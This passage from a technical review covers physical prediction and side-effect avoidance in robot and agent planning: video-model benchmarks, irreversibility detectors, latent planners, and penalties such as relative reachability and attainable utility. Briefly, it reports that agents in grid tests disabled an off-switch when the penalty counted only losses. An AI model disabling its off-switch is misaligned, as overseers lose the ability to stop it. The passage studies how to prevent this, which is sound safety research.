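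People did about ten points better on dominoes, where one object knocks over the next. A robot that predicts towers well but chains of contact badly might keep its arm away from the plates and still push a jug into them.

Li and colleagues then compared the majority answer from eight trained versions of each model with the majority answer from people. V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed on 26.4% of scenes, with a kappa of 0.48. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the two majorities disagreed on only 4.8% of scenes, with a kappa of 0.91. Two individuals would disagree more often, because each half contained about 50 people, whose individual differences mostly cancelled out. These kappas can't be compared directly with those for the vision-language models, because those models were compared with individual people.

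To measure shared mistakes, Li and colleagues divided the number of scenes that both judges got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This ratio averaged 0.41 for pairs of models and 0.26 for pairs of a model and people. If two judges each got a quarter of the scenes wrong and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1 scene in 16 and at least one on 7 in 16, for a ratio of about 0.14. The models and people therefore probably share some mistakes beyond chance, though fewer than the models share with each other. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models share systematic errors with each other but not with people is a little too strong.

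Li and colleagues think the models rely more on statistical regularities in the scenes than on forward simulation. Part of their evidence is that what happened after the video stopped predicted disagreement better than what was visible before. They point out that these later events are closely tied to the right answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

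Another kind of test needs no labelled answers. A video model predicts what comes next, and the researcher measures how far the prediction differs from what the video then shows, an error often called "surprise". If a model has learned that solid objects don't pass through each other, a ball that passes through a shelf should produce a larger error than one that lands on it.

In 2025, V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98% on IntPhys, which tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. The harder IntPhys 2, also from 2025, adds realistic scenes, moving cameras and more hidden objects. People are almost always right on it, but most models first scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Two groups have since trained classifiers to read the answer from the models' internal representations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that every model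 it tested, including V-JEPA 2, scored between roughly 55% and 68%. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, got 57.9% from a large version of V-JEPA 2. A model can therefore match people on Physion and still do little better than guessing on another physics test.

Hristov and colleagues also tested whether the error measures physical surprise. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap in one. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. If the error measured physical surprise, it should have been larger for the two physically impossible outcomes, stopping over the gap and falling through the solid platform.

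Instead, V-JEPA 2's average error was larger in both cases when the ball stopped, so a ball resting on a platform produced more "surprise" than a ball passing through it. The error depended on the ball's path, not on whether something was there to hold it up. The researchers also used separate scenes to set a cutoff above which an event counted as impossible. On new scenes, this cutoff gave 53.9% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 69% of possible events as impossible, including every ball that landed normally on the solid platform.

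Another test used still videos, made by repeating a single frame from scenes in Physion++, a later version of Physion. These usually produced a larger prediction error than the original moving scenes, although nothing happened in them. A robot that used prediction error as an alarm might therefore give a false alarm at a stack of plates that was standing still. The scenes were simulated, and the error might be a more reliable signal on ordinary video, which makes up most of V-JEPA 2's training data.

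The researchers also tested LeWorldModel and two other models that predict the results of actions. Giving these models the wrong action increased their error, so their predictions depend on the action, as planning requires. But changing the colours in the video also increased the error.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) also points out that most tests combine a model's error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so a high total may come from something other than the impossible event. With a stack of plates, for example, the error might be largest in the pattern of the tablecloth rather than at the joint that is giving way.

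### Videos of what happens next

Video generators can be tested on how well they predict what happens next. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from films of 66 real experiments, including falling dominoes. A model receives the start of an experiment, as a picture or a short clip, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video with the real film. Because real experiments don't repeat exactly, a film of a second run sets the best score a model could reasonably get. The project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, listed a best score of 29.5% on an early leaderboard from about the start of 2025.

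In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found problems with that score. Of the 198 descriptions, 69 were unclear or wrong, and 59 of the films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the researchers corrected these problems and changed the scoring, the ranking of six current generators changed considerably. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. Small differences on the original leaderboard may therefore be weak evidence of which model predicts physical events best.

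*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) measures physical quantities in the generated videos instead of comparing the videos with a film. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100. The early leaderboard measured something different, so this result doesn't show that generators have doubled their score since then.

A single score also combines errors that matter very differently for avoiding damage. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) distinguishes whether a model produces the consequence of an event from when the consequence happens and what physical form it takes. If a real stack of plates falls to the right, a generated video that shows it falling to the left half a second late would match the footage badly but still be a useful warning. A video in which the stack wobbles realistically and stays up could match most of the footage and give no warning.

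### Accuracy and broken plates

Suppose a robot has to get past 100 stacks of plates, half of which will fall if it goes straight ahead. It goes round a stack only when it predicts a fall. As before, going round takes 5 seconds, and the owner would give up 600 seconds to save a stack. The table applies the error rates that Zhang and colleagues found for four-block piles, to show how much accurate prediction helps protect the plates.

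| How the robot decides | Accuracy | Stacks broken | Detours | Total loss in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their smallest network | 90.1% | 5.5 | 49 | 3,540 |
| People's answers | 65.5% | 3.6 | 77 | 2,520 |
| Their most accurate network | 94.6% | 2.7 | 50 | 1,840 |
| Always goes round | no prediction | 0 | 100 | 500 |

People's answers protect more plates than the smallest network's because people miss fewer falls, even though the network is far more accurate overall. But a robot that predicts nothing and always takes the detour does better than any of them. Perfect predictions would do better still, with 50 detours and a loss of 250 seconds.

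The networks and people were judging whether a fall was more likely than not, while the owner wants the robot to go around if the chance of a fall is above 1 in 120. A network that gives probabilities could use that lower threshold, but the threshold depends on what the plates are worth, and none of these tests gives a model that information. Closer agreement with people wouldn't provide it either, and a model that copied every human answer, including the mistakes, would still break three or four stacks in a hundred.

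## Simulated planning experiments without costs or failure labels

Prediction tests can't show whether foresight prevents damage, because the model doesn't choose between plans. In November 2026, Hu, Chowdhury, and colleagues tested this more directly in simulation. They gave planners a goal and a world model trained on recordings of earlier actions, then measured how often the planners succeeded when they acted. The researchers didn't tell the planners how bad an accident would be or label the recordings that showed one.

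### Earlier detectors of irreversibility

Researchers had already found several ways to learn which changes are irreversible. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) together, one to do the task and a reset policy to put everything back. Before the agent takes an action, the method estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. In one experiment, a simulated arm had to push a puck to a target and could knock it out of reach. With this method, the arm learned the task with half as many manual resets as usual.

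Eysenbach and colleagues had to write a reward for a good reset, though. For the arm, the reward depended mainly on how far the puck was from its starting point, so breaking a vase beside the puck wouldn't have lowered it. They add that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

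Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, did not use a reset reward. They trained a network to give each state a number $h$ that rises as much as possible over time, on average. The training data were recordings of an agent acting at random, and a second term in the training keeps $h$ from growing without limit. Walking leaves $h$ roughly unchanged because a random agent goes back as often as it goes forward, but breaking a vase raises $h$ because the vase stays broken. In a 7 by 7 grid with vases in about half the cells, $h$ in effect counted the broken vases, rising by roughly the same amount for each one.

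They then trained an agent to reach a goal in this grid and subtracted 4 points whenever $h$ jumped. The agent broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often, perhaps partly because vases sometimes blocked every route. The researchers chose this heavy penalty themselves. The points for getting closer to the goal add up to the same total on any route that reaches it, and each extra step subtracts 0.1. Ignoring discounting, breaking a vase therefore lost the agent as many points as 40 extra steps, more than the 30-step limit on an episode.

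A learned arrow of time can also be misleading. Rahaman and colleagues note that a network trained on recordings of someone repairing broken pottery could learn that vases become whole over time. When they added a clock to the input image, $h$ rose at every step, whether or not anything had broken.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a classifier to put two moments from a recording in order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them. In one of their tasks, called Turf, an agent can spoil grass and still reach its goal. The agent avoided the grass when the researchers penalised irreversible steps, or when they blocked actions that crossed a hand-set threshold. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility only within a fixed time window and for applying one threshold to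 every situation. It proposes rolling the agent back after a bad step, which isn't possible when the damage is permanent, as with a broken plate.

### How Sense learns that a tipped cup stays tipped

Hu's method, Sense, needs no separate detector, because it builds irreversibility into the codes that the planner already uses. It compares codes with the one-way distance introduced earlier, which counts only the coordinates that increase. The encoder has a single training task: given one frame, pick out the frame that came later in the same recording from a batch of candidates. Let $d_1, \dots, d_n$ be the distances from the given frame to the candidates, numbered so that the first candidate is the right one. The right candidate then gets the probability

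$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} e^{\,d_1 - d_k}}.$$

$P$ is high when the frame that actually came later is much closer than the others. Training minimizes the average of the loss $-\log P$.

Suppose the given frame shows a tipped cup. The correct later frame shows the same tipped cup, at distance 0, and the only other candidate shows an upright one. If the upright cup is at distance 0.5, the correct later frame gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$ and the loss is 0.47. At distance 9, the loss is almost zero. Training therefore increases the distance from tipped to upright, but keeps the distance from upright to tipped short because tipped cups often follow upright ones in the recordings.

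Hu compared Sense with three other methods of training the same encoder on the same recordings, including LeWorldModel's method. In a plot of the codes for cups at 200 positions, Sense put the upright cups along one curve and the tipped cups along another, while the other three methods mixed the two.

To score a plan, Sense adds the distance from the predicted outcome to the goal and the distance from the goal back to the outcome. This round trip has the same length in both directions, but it can still express "no way back". Sommer and Schilling prove that no symmetric distance can equal the number of steps between states when that number depends on the direction, but the round trip doesn't estimate a number of steps. With the codes from the earlier example, (2, 9) for an upright cup and (3, 0) for a tipped one, the round trip is 10, although tipping the cup takes one step. The bound on symmetric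 distances assumes that one step covers a distance of at most 1, so it doesn't apply here. Sense needs the one-way distance for training, and can then plan with a symmetric one.

### Detecting accidents and avoiding them

Hu tested the methods in four small worlds, each with five possible actions and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels:

- In Cup, a hard push tips the cup over with a probability of 0.8.
- In Cliff, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping over a drop.
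- In Sokoban, pushing a box up to a wall puts most squares out of its reach for good, and nothing in the picture marks the mistake.
- In Pendulum, the agent has to balance a pole, which it can't raise again after a fall.

To measure detection, Hu gave each change of state a danger score, which was the distance from the new state back to the old one for Sense and the distance between the two states for the other methods, whose distances are symmetric. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen irreversible change scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also gives the share of trials that failed at the longest goal distance Hu tested, which was 40 steps in Cup and 15 in Pendulum.

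| | Cup | Cliff | Sokoban | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUC), Sense | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Detection (AUC), LeWorldModel | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Failed trials, Sense | 0% | 1% | 4% | 33% |
| Failed trials, the other three methods | 38–52% | 41–76% | 29–68% | 49–65% |

LeWorldModel's low AUC shows only that irreversible changes don't move its codes farther than ordinary ones do. The codes may still contain information about those changes. In a task with a T-shaped block, Maes and colleagues predicted the block's position from the codes with a correlation of 0.99. A classifier might also detect tipped cups from the codes, but that wouldn't help a planner that uses only the distance between codes.

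*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar gap in another test of a published latent world model. Planning succeeded 26%, 88% and 98% of the time under three different objectives. The third objective predicted spatial distance less accurately than the second (0.82 against 0.99) but produced better plans because it reflected reachability better. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a component to the world model that estimates whether a target can be reached in the remaining steps. Like Sense, this component learns from the order of frames in the recordings.

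The distances hardly matter for nearby goals. When the goal was three steps away, LeWorldModel reached it without an accident in at least 96% of trials in every world. The planner can search all 125 possible sequences of three actions, and one of them usually ends at the goal. When the goal is distant, the planner must choose among sequences that all end far from it, so it relies on the distances to find a safe way there. In Cup and Cliff, most of the other methods' failures at the farthest goals were irreversible events.

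Hu then replaced the learned predictions with exactly correct ones. LeWorldModel still failed in 42% of trials in Cliff and 54% in Cup, about as often as before. This is strong evidence that the failures came from how the planner compared outcomes.

In another test, the agent looked only one step ahead and the direct route to the goal always crossed the cliff. With LeWorldModel, it never reached the goal and fell in 64% of runs. With Sense, it reached 87% of the goals and never fell.

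However, detecting accidents is not enough to avoid them. One method Hu compared, which trains against a slowly updated copy of its own encoder, detected falls in Cliff with an AUC of 0.92 but reached goals three steps away in only 11% of trials.

Hu trained a version of Sense with a symmetric distance and otherwise the same loss. On the way to the farthest goals in Cup, this version tipped the cup in 33% of trials, while Sense never did. In Pendulum, Sense was much better than the symmetric version at telling falls from ordinary movements (0.95 against 0.43), but the pole still fell in 22% of trials with Sense, compared with 20% with the symmetric version. Recognising falls better did not make them less frequent, possibly because the pole was often already moving too fast to stop by the time a fall came within the planner's three-step search.

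### Planning over several possible futures

In most of Hu's worlds, the same action always has the same result. Chowdhury and colleagues studied accidents that happen by chance. Their method, Contingent Latent Planning, leaves a trained LeWorldModel unchanged and adds three parts to it.

One part is a sampler, which adds a learned random offset to each prediction so that the same plan can lead to different futures. It trains on the score

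$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde z - z \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde z - \tilde z' \rVert,$$

where $z$ is the code of what really happened and $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z'$ are two samples. Lower is better. Take the ice that breaks half the time, with code 1 for an agent that has crossed and 0 for one in the water. A sampler that always gives 0.5 scores 0.5. One that gives 0 and 1 equally often scores $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, so training favours keeping the two outcomes apart. The researchers train the sampler on 5,000 episodes that LeWorldModel never had. LeWorldModel can memorise how its own training episodes ended, and its errors on them would make the world look too predictable.

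Another part is the learned quasimetric, which estimates how many steps from the goal the agent is at the end of a simulated future. Each step is a block of five actions. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away across the ice and 20 steps away around it, the planner looks five steps ahead, and the learned distance is capped at 50. A future in which the agent crosses safely scores 10, and one in which it falls scores $5 + 50 = 55$. The planner averages eight futures, about as many as the three to seven simulations that people seem to run. If the agent falls in two of the eight, the average is $(6 \times 10 + 2 \times 55)/8 = 21.25$, which is more than 20, so the planner goes around. If it falls in only one, the average is about 15.6 and the planner crosses.

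The remaining part, branching, lets a plan depend on what the agent learns along the way. Suppose two doors lead to the goal, each 10 steps away, and one is locked. A wrong guess adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner that must commit to one sequence of actions can't use what the switch shows, but with branching, it can plan to visit the switch first and then choose a door.

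Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. In seven of them, an irreversible accident happens on about half of typical crossings. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal. The last column shows the result for the best of three policies that learned from the same recordings to choose actions directly, without predicting what would happen next.

| Task and what can go wrong | LeWorldModel's own planner | Contingent Latent Planning | Best policy without planning |
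|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom-Trap: the agent falls through ice | 75.0 | 99.5 | 67.0 |
| TwoRoom-Bridge: the agent falls at one of two doors | 39.0 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Reacher-Thin: an arm breaks on a narrow patch | 60.5 | 92.0 | 78.0 |
| Reacher-Hazard: an arm breaks on a wider patch | 57.0 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| PushT-Pusher: the pusher falls into a pit | 46.0 | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| PushT-Pit: the pushed block falls into a pit | 37.5 | 13.5 | 42.0 |
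| Cube-Drop: a carried cube slips into a hole | 0.0 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| TwoRoom-LockedDoor: one door is locked | 0.0 | 71.0 | 7.0 |
| TwoRoom-Slip: random pushes move the agent | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The new method averaged 66.8% over the nine tasks, compared with 45.4% for LeWorldModel's own planner. Two of those tasks, the locked door and the random pushes, involve nothing irreversible. On the other seven, the new method averaged 61.4% and the best single policy 58.9%. Predicting futures helped a lot in navigation and reaching tasks, but a policy that makes no such predictions did better at moving objects. Evidently, some of the benefit of recorded accidents doesn't require predicting outcomes with a world model.

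### Which parts made the difference

To separate the effects of the three parts, Chowdhury and colleagues used the four tasks with ice, doors and arms. Without the hazard, a planner that predicts a single future solves these tasks at least 99.5% of the time, so the hazard causes nearly all the failures.

| Parts in use | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Sampled futures | 61.9% |
| Learned time to the goal | 67.9% |
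| Sampled futures and learned time | 88.9% |
| All three | 91.4% |

Sampling futures raised success by 21 points when the planner scored them by time to the goal, but by only 6.5 when it scored them by ordinary distance. On the wider arm patch, sampling with ordinary distance lowered success from 56.0% to 44.5%. This fits the view that planners need other abilities besides prediction. The broken arm appears in the sampled futures, but a planner that scores it as close to the goal is unlikely to avoid it.

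The researchers also replaced the learned time with a symmetric version while keeping the same eight futures. Success fell from 88.9% to 61.1%, slightly below the 61.9% for ordinary distance. With 32 futures, the symmetric version averaged 59.2% over the four tasks, against 80.0% for the learned time, though it did slightly better on the task with two doors (78.0% against 76.0%). Apart from that small exception, the results agree well with the bound on symmetric distances.

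More computing doesn't replace the sampler. Giving a planner with a single predicted future at least 20 times as many candidate plans helped by 10 points on the ice and hardly changed the results elsewhere. Chowdhury and colleagues also used a simple classifier to check whether predictions made near a hazard showed the accident. When an accident was about to happen, the single prediction usually looked accident-free. The share of sampled futures that showed an accident separated the moments that ended badly from the others with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the single prediction.

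Branching added only 1 to 4 points on these four tasks, because the ice gives way without warning and the planner can't learn anything useful beforehand. On the task with the locked door, a planner with a perfect simulator succeeded 59% of the time without branching and 87% with it. A robot beside a stack of plates might benefit in the same way if it could look at the stack from another side before reaching past it, but only if it looks before doing anything irreversible.

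### Failures at moving objects

The method succeeded only 13.5% of the time on PushT-Pit and 0.5% on Cube-Drop, the tasks most like moving objects in a kitchen. Most of these failures had little to do with the hazard. With the hazard switched off, a planner that used one predicted future and the learned estimate of time to the goal still succeeded only 19.5% and 0% of the time.

In Cube-Drop, the robot arm fills most of the picture, and LeWorldModel's encoding of the image barely changes when the cube moves. The planner therefore drops the cube and moves the arm into the pose shown in the goal image. A planner could break a stack of plates in a corner of the picture for the same reason. A goal image that shows the plates intact protects them only if the encoding changes noticeably when they break.

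In PushT-Pit, the safe route takes the block around the pit, and the pusher first has to move away from its position in the goal image. The new method's planner looks five steps ahead and rarely completes this route. LeWorldModel's own planner pushes the block straight across the pit and loses it in some episodes, but still succeeds more often. The success percentages count only arrivals at the goal, so they don't show whether the new method lost fewer blocks.

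### What "without cost signals" leaves in

Neither method uses a cost signal or failure labels in training. Hu uses labels only to evaluate detection. The planners still had a lot of help, including a picture of the goal.

The recordings contain many accidents. If two of the five actions in Cup are hard pushes, a random agent tips an upright cup about once every three steps. The cup then stays tipped for about seven more steps before a reset, so 50,000 steps contain roughly 5,000 tipped cups. In the Reacher-Hazard data, the arm breaks in 21.6% of 15,000 episodes, or about 3,200 times. Maes and colleagues list LeWorldModel's need for recordings with enough coverage as a limitation, and here coverage has to include the damage itself. Simulated damage harms nothing real, but a household robot would need recordings of other people's accidents or would have to generalise from cheap objects to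 valuable ones. Neither experiment tests these approaches.

Chowdhury and colleagues also used the simulator's log of positions to pick out extra training examples from the moments just before a possible accident. These moments are rare, but they made up half of the sampler's training sequences. Finding them requires knowing where the ice is, and video from a kitchen camera doesn't come with the dangerous places labeled.

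Both methods also depend on how researchers divide the recordings into episodes, because they learn from the order of events within each episode. A reset that sets the cup upright starts a new episode, so it never counts as reversing the change. Continuous video of a home has no such divisions, so someone would have to cut it wherever people replace broken things.

Accidents are also easy to spot in most of these worlds. In all seven of Chowdhury and colleagues' tasks with accidents, the agent or object turns dark afterwards, and in Cliff a fallen agent has a different shade. Sokoban is a better test because its irreversible pushes are harder to spot, and Sense still detected them almost perfectly.

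The cap on the learned distance acts much like a penalty for falling. Chowdhury and colleagues set it at 50 steps for every task. An episode of TwoRoom-Trap lasts only 10 steps (50 actions), so a fall can waste at most 10 steps but counts as 50. This makes the planner more cautious than it would need to be just to save time. The setting is probably sensible, but it means that people chose how bad a fall should look, even though they never explicitly penalized falling.

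### Accidents that leave the goal within reach

Neither paper's tasks measure side effects like breaking a bystander's plates. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, every irreversible accident makes the goal unreachable, and in Hu's, the goal never shows a tipped cup. In both cases, avoiding the accident is part of reaching the goal, as it is for a person solving Sokoban.

The older experiments come closer. An agent that destroys vases in Rahaman and colleagues' grid, or grass in Turf, can still reach its goal. Eysenbach and colleagues built a grid with two equally good goals, one of which the agent could never leave, and their reset policy kept the agent out of that one. But each of these agents avoided irreversible changes because of an added penalty, threshold or reward for resetting.

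An experimenter could test Sense on this by putting a vase on the shortest path in Cliff, letting the agent walk through it without slowing down, and training on recordings in which vases break. One group of trials would use a goal picture that shows the vase intact, and another would score only the agent's position. If the agent went around the vase in the first group and through it in the second, the picture would have protected the vase. To protect it in the second group, the experimenter could subtract Sense's danger score from the value of each plan, but would first have to decide how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid breaking a vase.

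## Simulated experiments with side-effect penalties

A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings or closes off options. This gives the agent a reason to walk around a vase even if it could reach its goal by walking through it. The designer has to decide how to measure a change, what to compare it with, and how large the penalty should be. Researchers developed the best-known penalties between 2018 and 2020 and tested them in small simulated worlds. More recent work has extended these penalties and also trained agents with explicit costs inside world models.

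### Counting the situations an agent closes off

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method, the agent receives $r - \beta d$ at each step, where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how much the agent has closed off, and $\beta$ is a weight. Their measure, relative reachability, is

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s$ is the situation after the agent's action, and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. $R$ is the reachability defined earlier, and the sum runs over all possible situations $y$.

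Suppose an agent in a room of four squares starts at A, in the top left, and has to reach D, in the bottom right. B, in the top right, holds a stack of plates that breaks if the agent steps there, and C, in the bottom left, is empty. The room has seven possible situations: three with whole plates (the agent at A, C or D) and four with broken ones (the agent on any square).

The agent can still reach all seven situations if it stays at A, but only the four with broken plates if it steps onto B. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), $d$ for stepping onto B is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43. Stepping onto C leaves all seven reachable, so $d$ is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving further from a situation also counts a little, and $d$ becomes 0.39 for B and 0.06 for C.

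Suppose the floor at C is slippery and the agent loses 4 points by going that way. If the agent incurs the undiscounted penalty once, it spares the plates only when $\beta$ is above $4/0.43 \approx 9.3$. The choice of $\beta$ therefore determines how large a detour the agent will take to spare the plates, even though plates don't appear in the formula.

### Preserving the ability to earn other rewards

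Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. It penalises changes in how well the agent could do at other tasks, each represented by an auxiliary reward. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then receives

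$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The table gives these values for two auxiliary rewards in the four-square room, with a discount of 0.9.

| Auxiliary reward | Stay at A | Step onto B | Step onto C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per step at D with whole plates | 7.29 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 1 point per step at A, whatever the plates are like | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

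Breaking the plates changes the values by 7.29 and 0.9, which is 47% of the total for staying put. Stepping onto C changes them by 0.81 and 0.9, or about 10%. The two moves differ only in how much they change the value for the reward that depends on the plates. Turner and colleagues gave every situation a random value in each auxiliary reward, so nearly all of their rewards would depend on the plates to some extent. They normally used 30 such rewards, but five were enough.

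The formula counts gains as well as losses, so stepping onto C adds 0.81 to the penalty even though it brings the agent closer to D. It counts gains because an agent about to be switched off could earn more of almost any reward by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would allow this.

### The baseline and the incentives it creates

Both penalties compare the agent's situation with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can cause new bad behaviour.

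| Baseline | Unwanted incentive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | Block changes that other people make | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Undo the result of the task | Rescuing a vase from a belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back |
| What would have happened without the agent's latest action | Ignore damage already under way | Leaving a door open so that the wind knocks over a vase |

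In the sushi example, the customer's meal makes the starting situation unreachable, so the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing the meal. In the rescue example, the vase would have broken at the end of the belt if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a change at every later step until the agent puts it back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step removes both incentives, because it penalizes each change only once. However, if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. The method therefore has to predict what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, if the agent did nothing from then on.

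Even these predictions don't solve the open-door problem from Krakovna and colleagues (2020). The agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and when it does, it is penalized for the predicted damage, a broken vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

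But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent, so a baseline that encourages closing the door can also encourage putting the vase back. To tell the two actions apart, the agent needs to know that rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task. "Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. For a driver on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would add nothing to the penalty.

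### Results in small grids

In a 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared the penalties in four grids, with scores from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the rescue test, so these two tests mainly show whether a penalty makes an agent worse. Some penalties did. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi test when the starting situation was the baseline, and discounted relative reachability scored 0 on the rescue test with the never-acted baseline.

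The box grid tests whether a penalty prevents damage. The agent has to push a box out of its way, either permanently into a corner or to the side by a slightly longer route. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0. It also scored 0 with a penalty for being unable to return to the baseline, because either push leaves it on the other side of the box with no way back to that state. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, it scored close to 1.

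In the last grid, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses, but not when the measure also counted gains.

For each penalty and grid, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best, counting the side effect. The agent never saw this score, but the tuning used information that a designer wouldn't have if the damage were unforeseen.

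Turner and colleagues ran tests on five grids, including one with an off-switch. Their method passed all five, relative reachability with the never-acted baseline passed three, and an ordinary agent passed two. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains.

The future-tasks method of 2020 gives a bonus for remaining able to do other things. In a world without chance, an agent that finishes its task in situation $s$ receives

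$$\frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\min\big(R(s;y),\,R(s';y)\big),$$

where $s'$ is the situation if it had never acted. Taking the smaller value means that the agent gains nothing by keeping open an option that would have closed anyway. Since $\min(a,b) = b - \max(b-a,0)$ and the agent can't influence $s'$, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with this baseline.

The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, except in the sushi grid, where it gives the average number of interferences. In the coin grids, the agent has to collect coins behind boxes, and it can save time by pushing the boxes into places they can't be moved out of.

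| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The vase result is the most relevant to the plates. The vase doesn't block the goal, and nobody told the agent to protect it, but the agent with the exact bonus always went around it. The planners in the experiments by Hu and by Chowdhury and colleagues had no such reason to avoid harmless shortcuts through other people's property. The coin grids show why rewarding a return to the start isn't enough. Collected coins disappear, so the agent loses that reward whether or not it traps the boxes.

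Results were less reliable when a neural network estimated the bonus, but only that version could scale up. With three boxes, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

### SafeLife and larger changing worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a small disturbance can spread. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with what they would have been without the agent, so 0 means no damage.

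Agents without a penalty caused a lot of damage. As they learned to focus on the task, side effects fell by 30% to 50%, but further gains in skill didn't make them any safer. On removal tasks in otherwise still worlds, a simple penalty of 1 point for every cell that differed from its starting state lowered the side-effect score from 0.27 to 0.19 and the task score from 0.76 to 0.70. A penalty of 2 points per cell lowered them to 0.10 and 0.53.

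The same penalty increased damage in worlds where new yellow cells kept appearing at random. With a penalty of half a point per cell, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about what random variation alone would produce, to 0.91. The agents were destroying new growth to restore the starting state, much like the agent that takes the sushi. In a task where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut success from 64% to 6.7% and didn't reduce damage to the green patterns.

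Attainable utility preservation did better in these changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary reward. An encoder trained on frames from random exploration compressed each frame into a single number, which served as the reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects left | Reward |
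|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building, with random new cells | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, one more or less arbitrary reward works. The researchers suggest that destroying patterns makes most rewards harder to earn, so the damage will lower what the agent can earn from almost any of them. However, the size of the benefit is uncertain. In another set of runs on the easiest building task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The simple starting-state penalty also prevented more damage than the researchers' method on the removal task and on the harder of the two static building tasks, though agents using it usually earned no reward once new cells appeared at random. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ far enough, their own agent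 stopped moving.

### Newer penalties and the values they leave out

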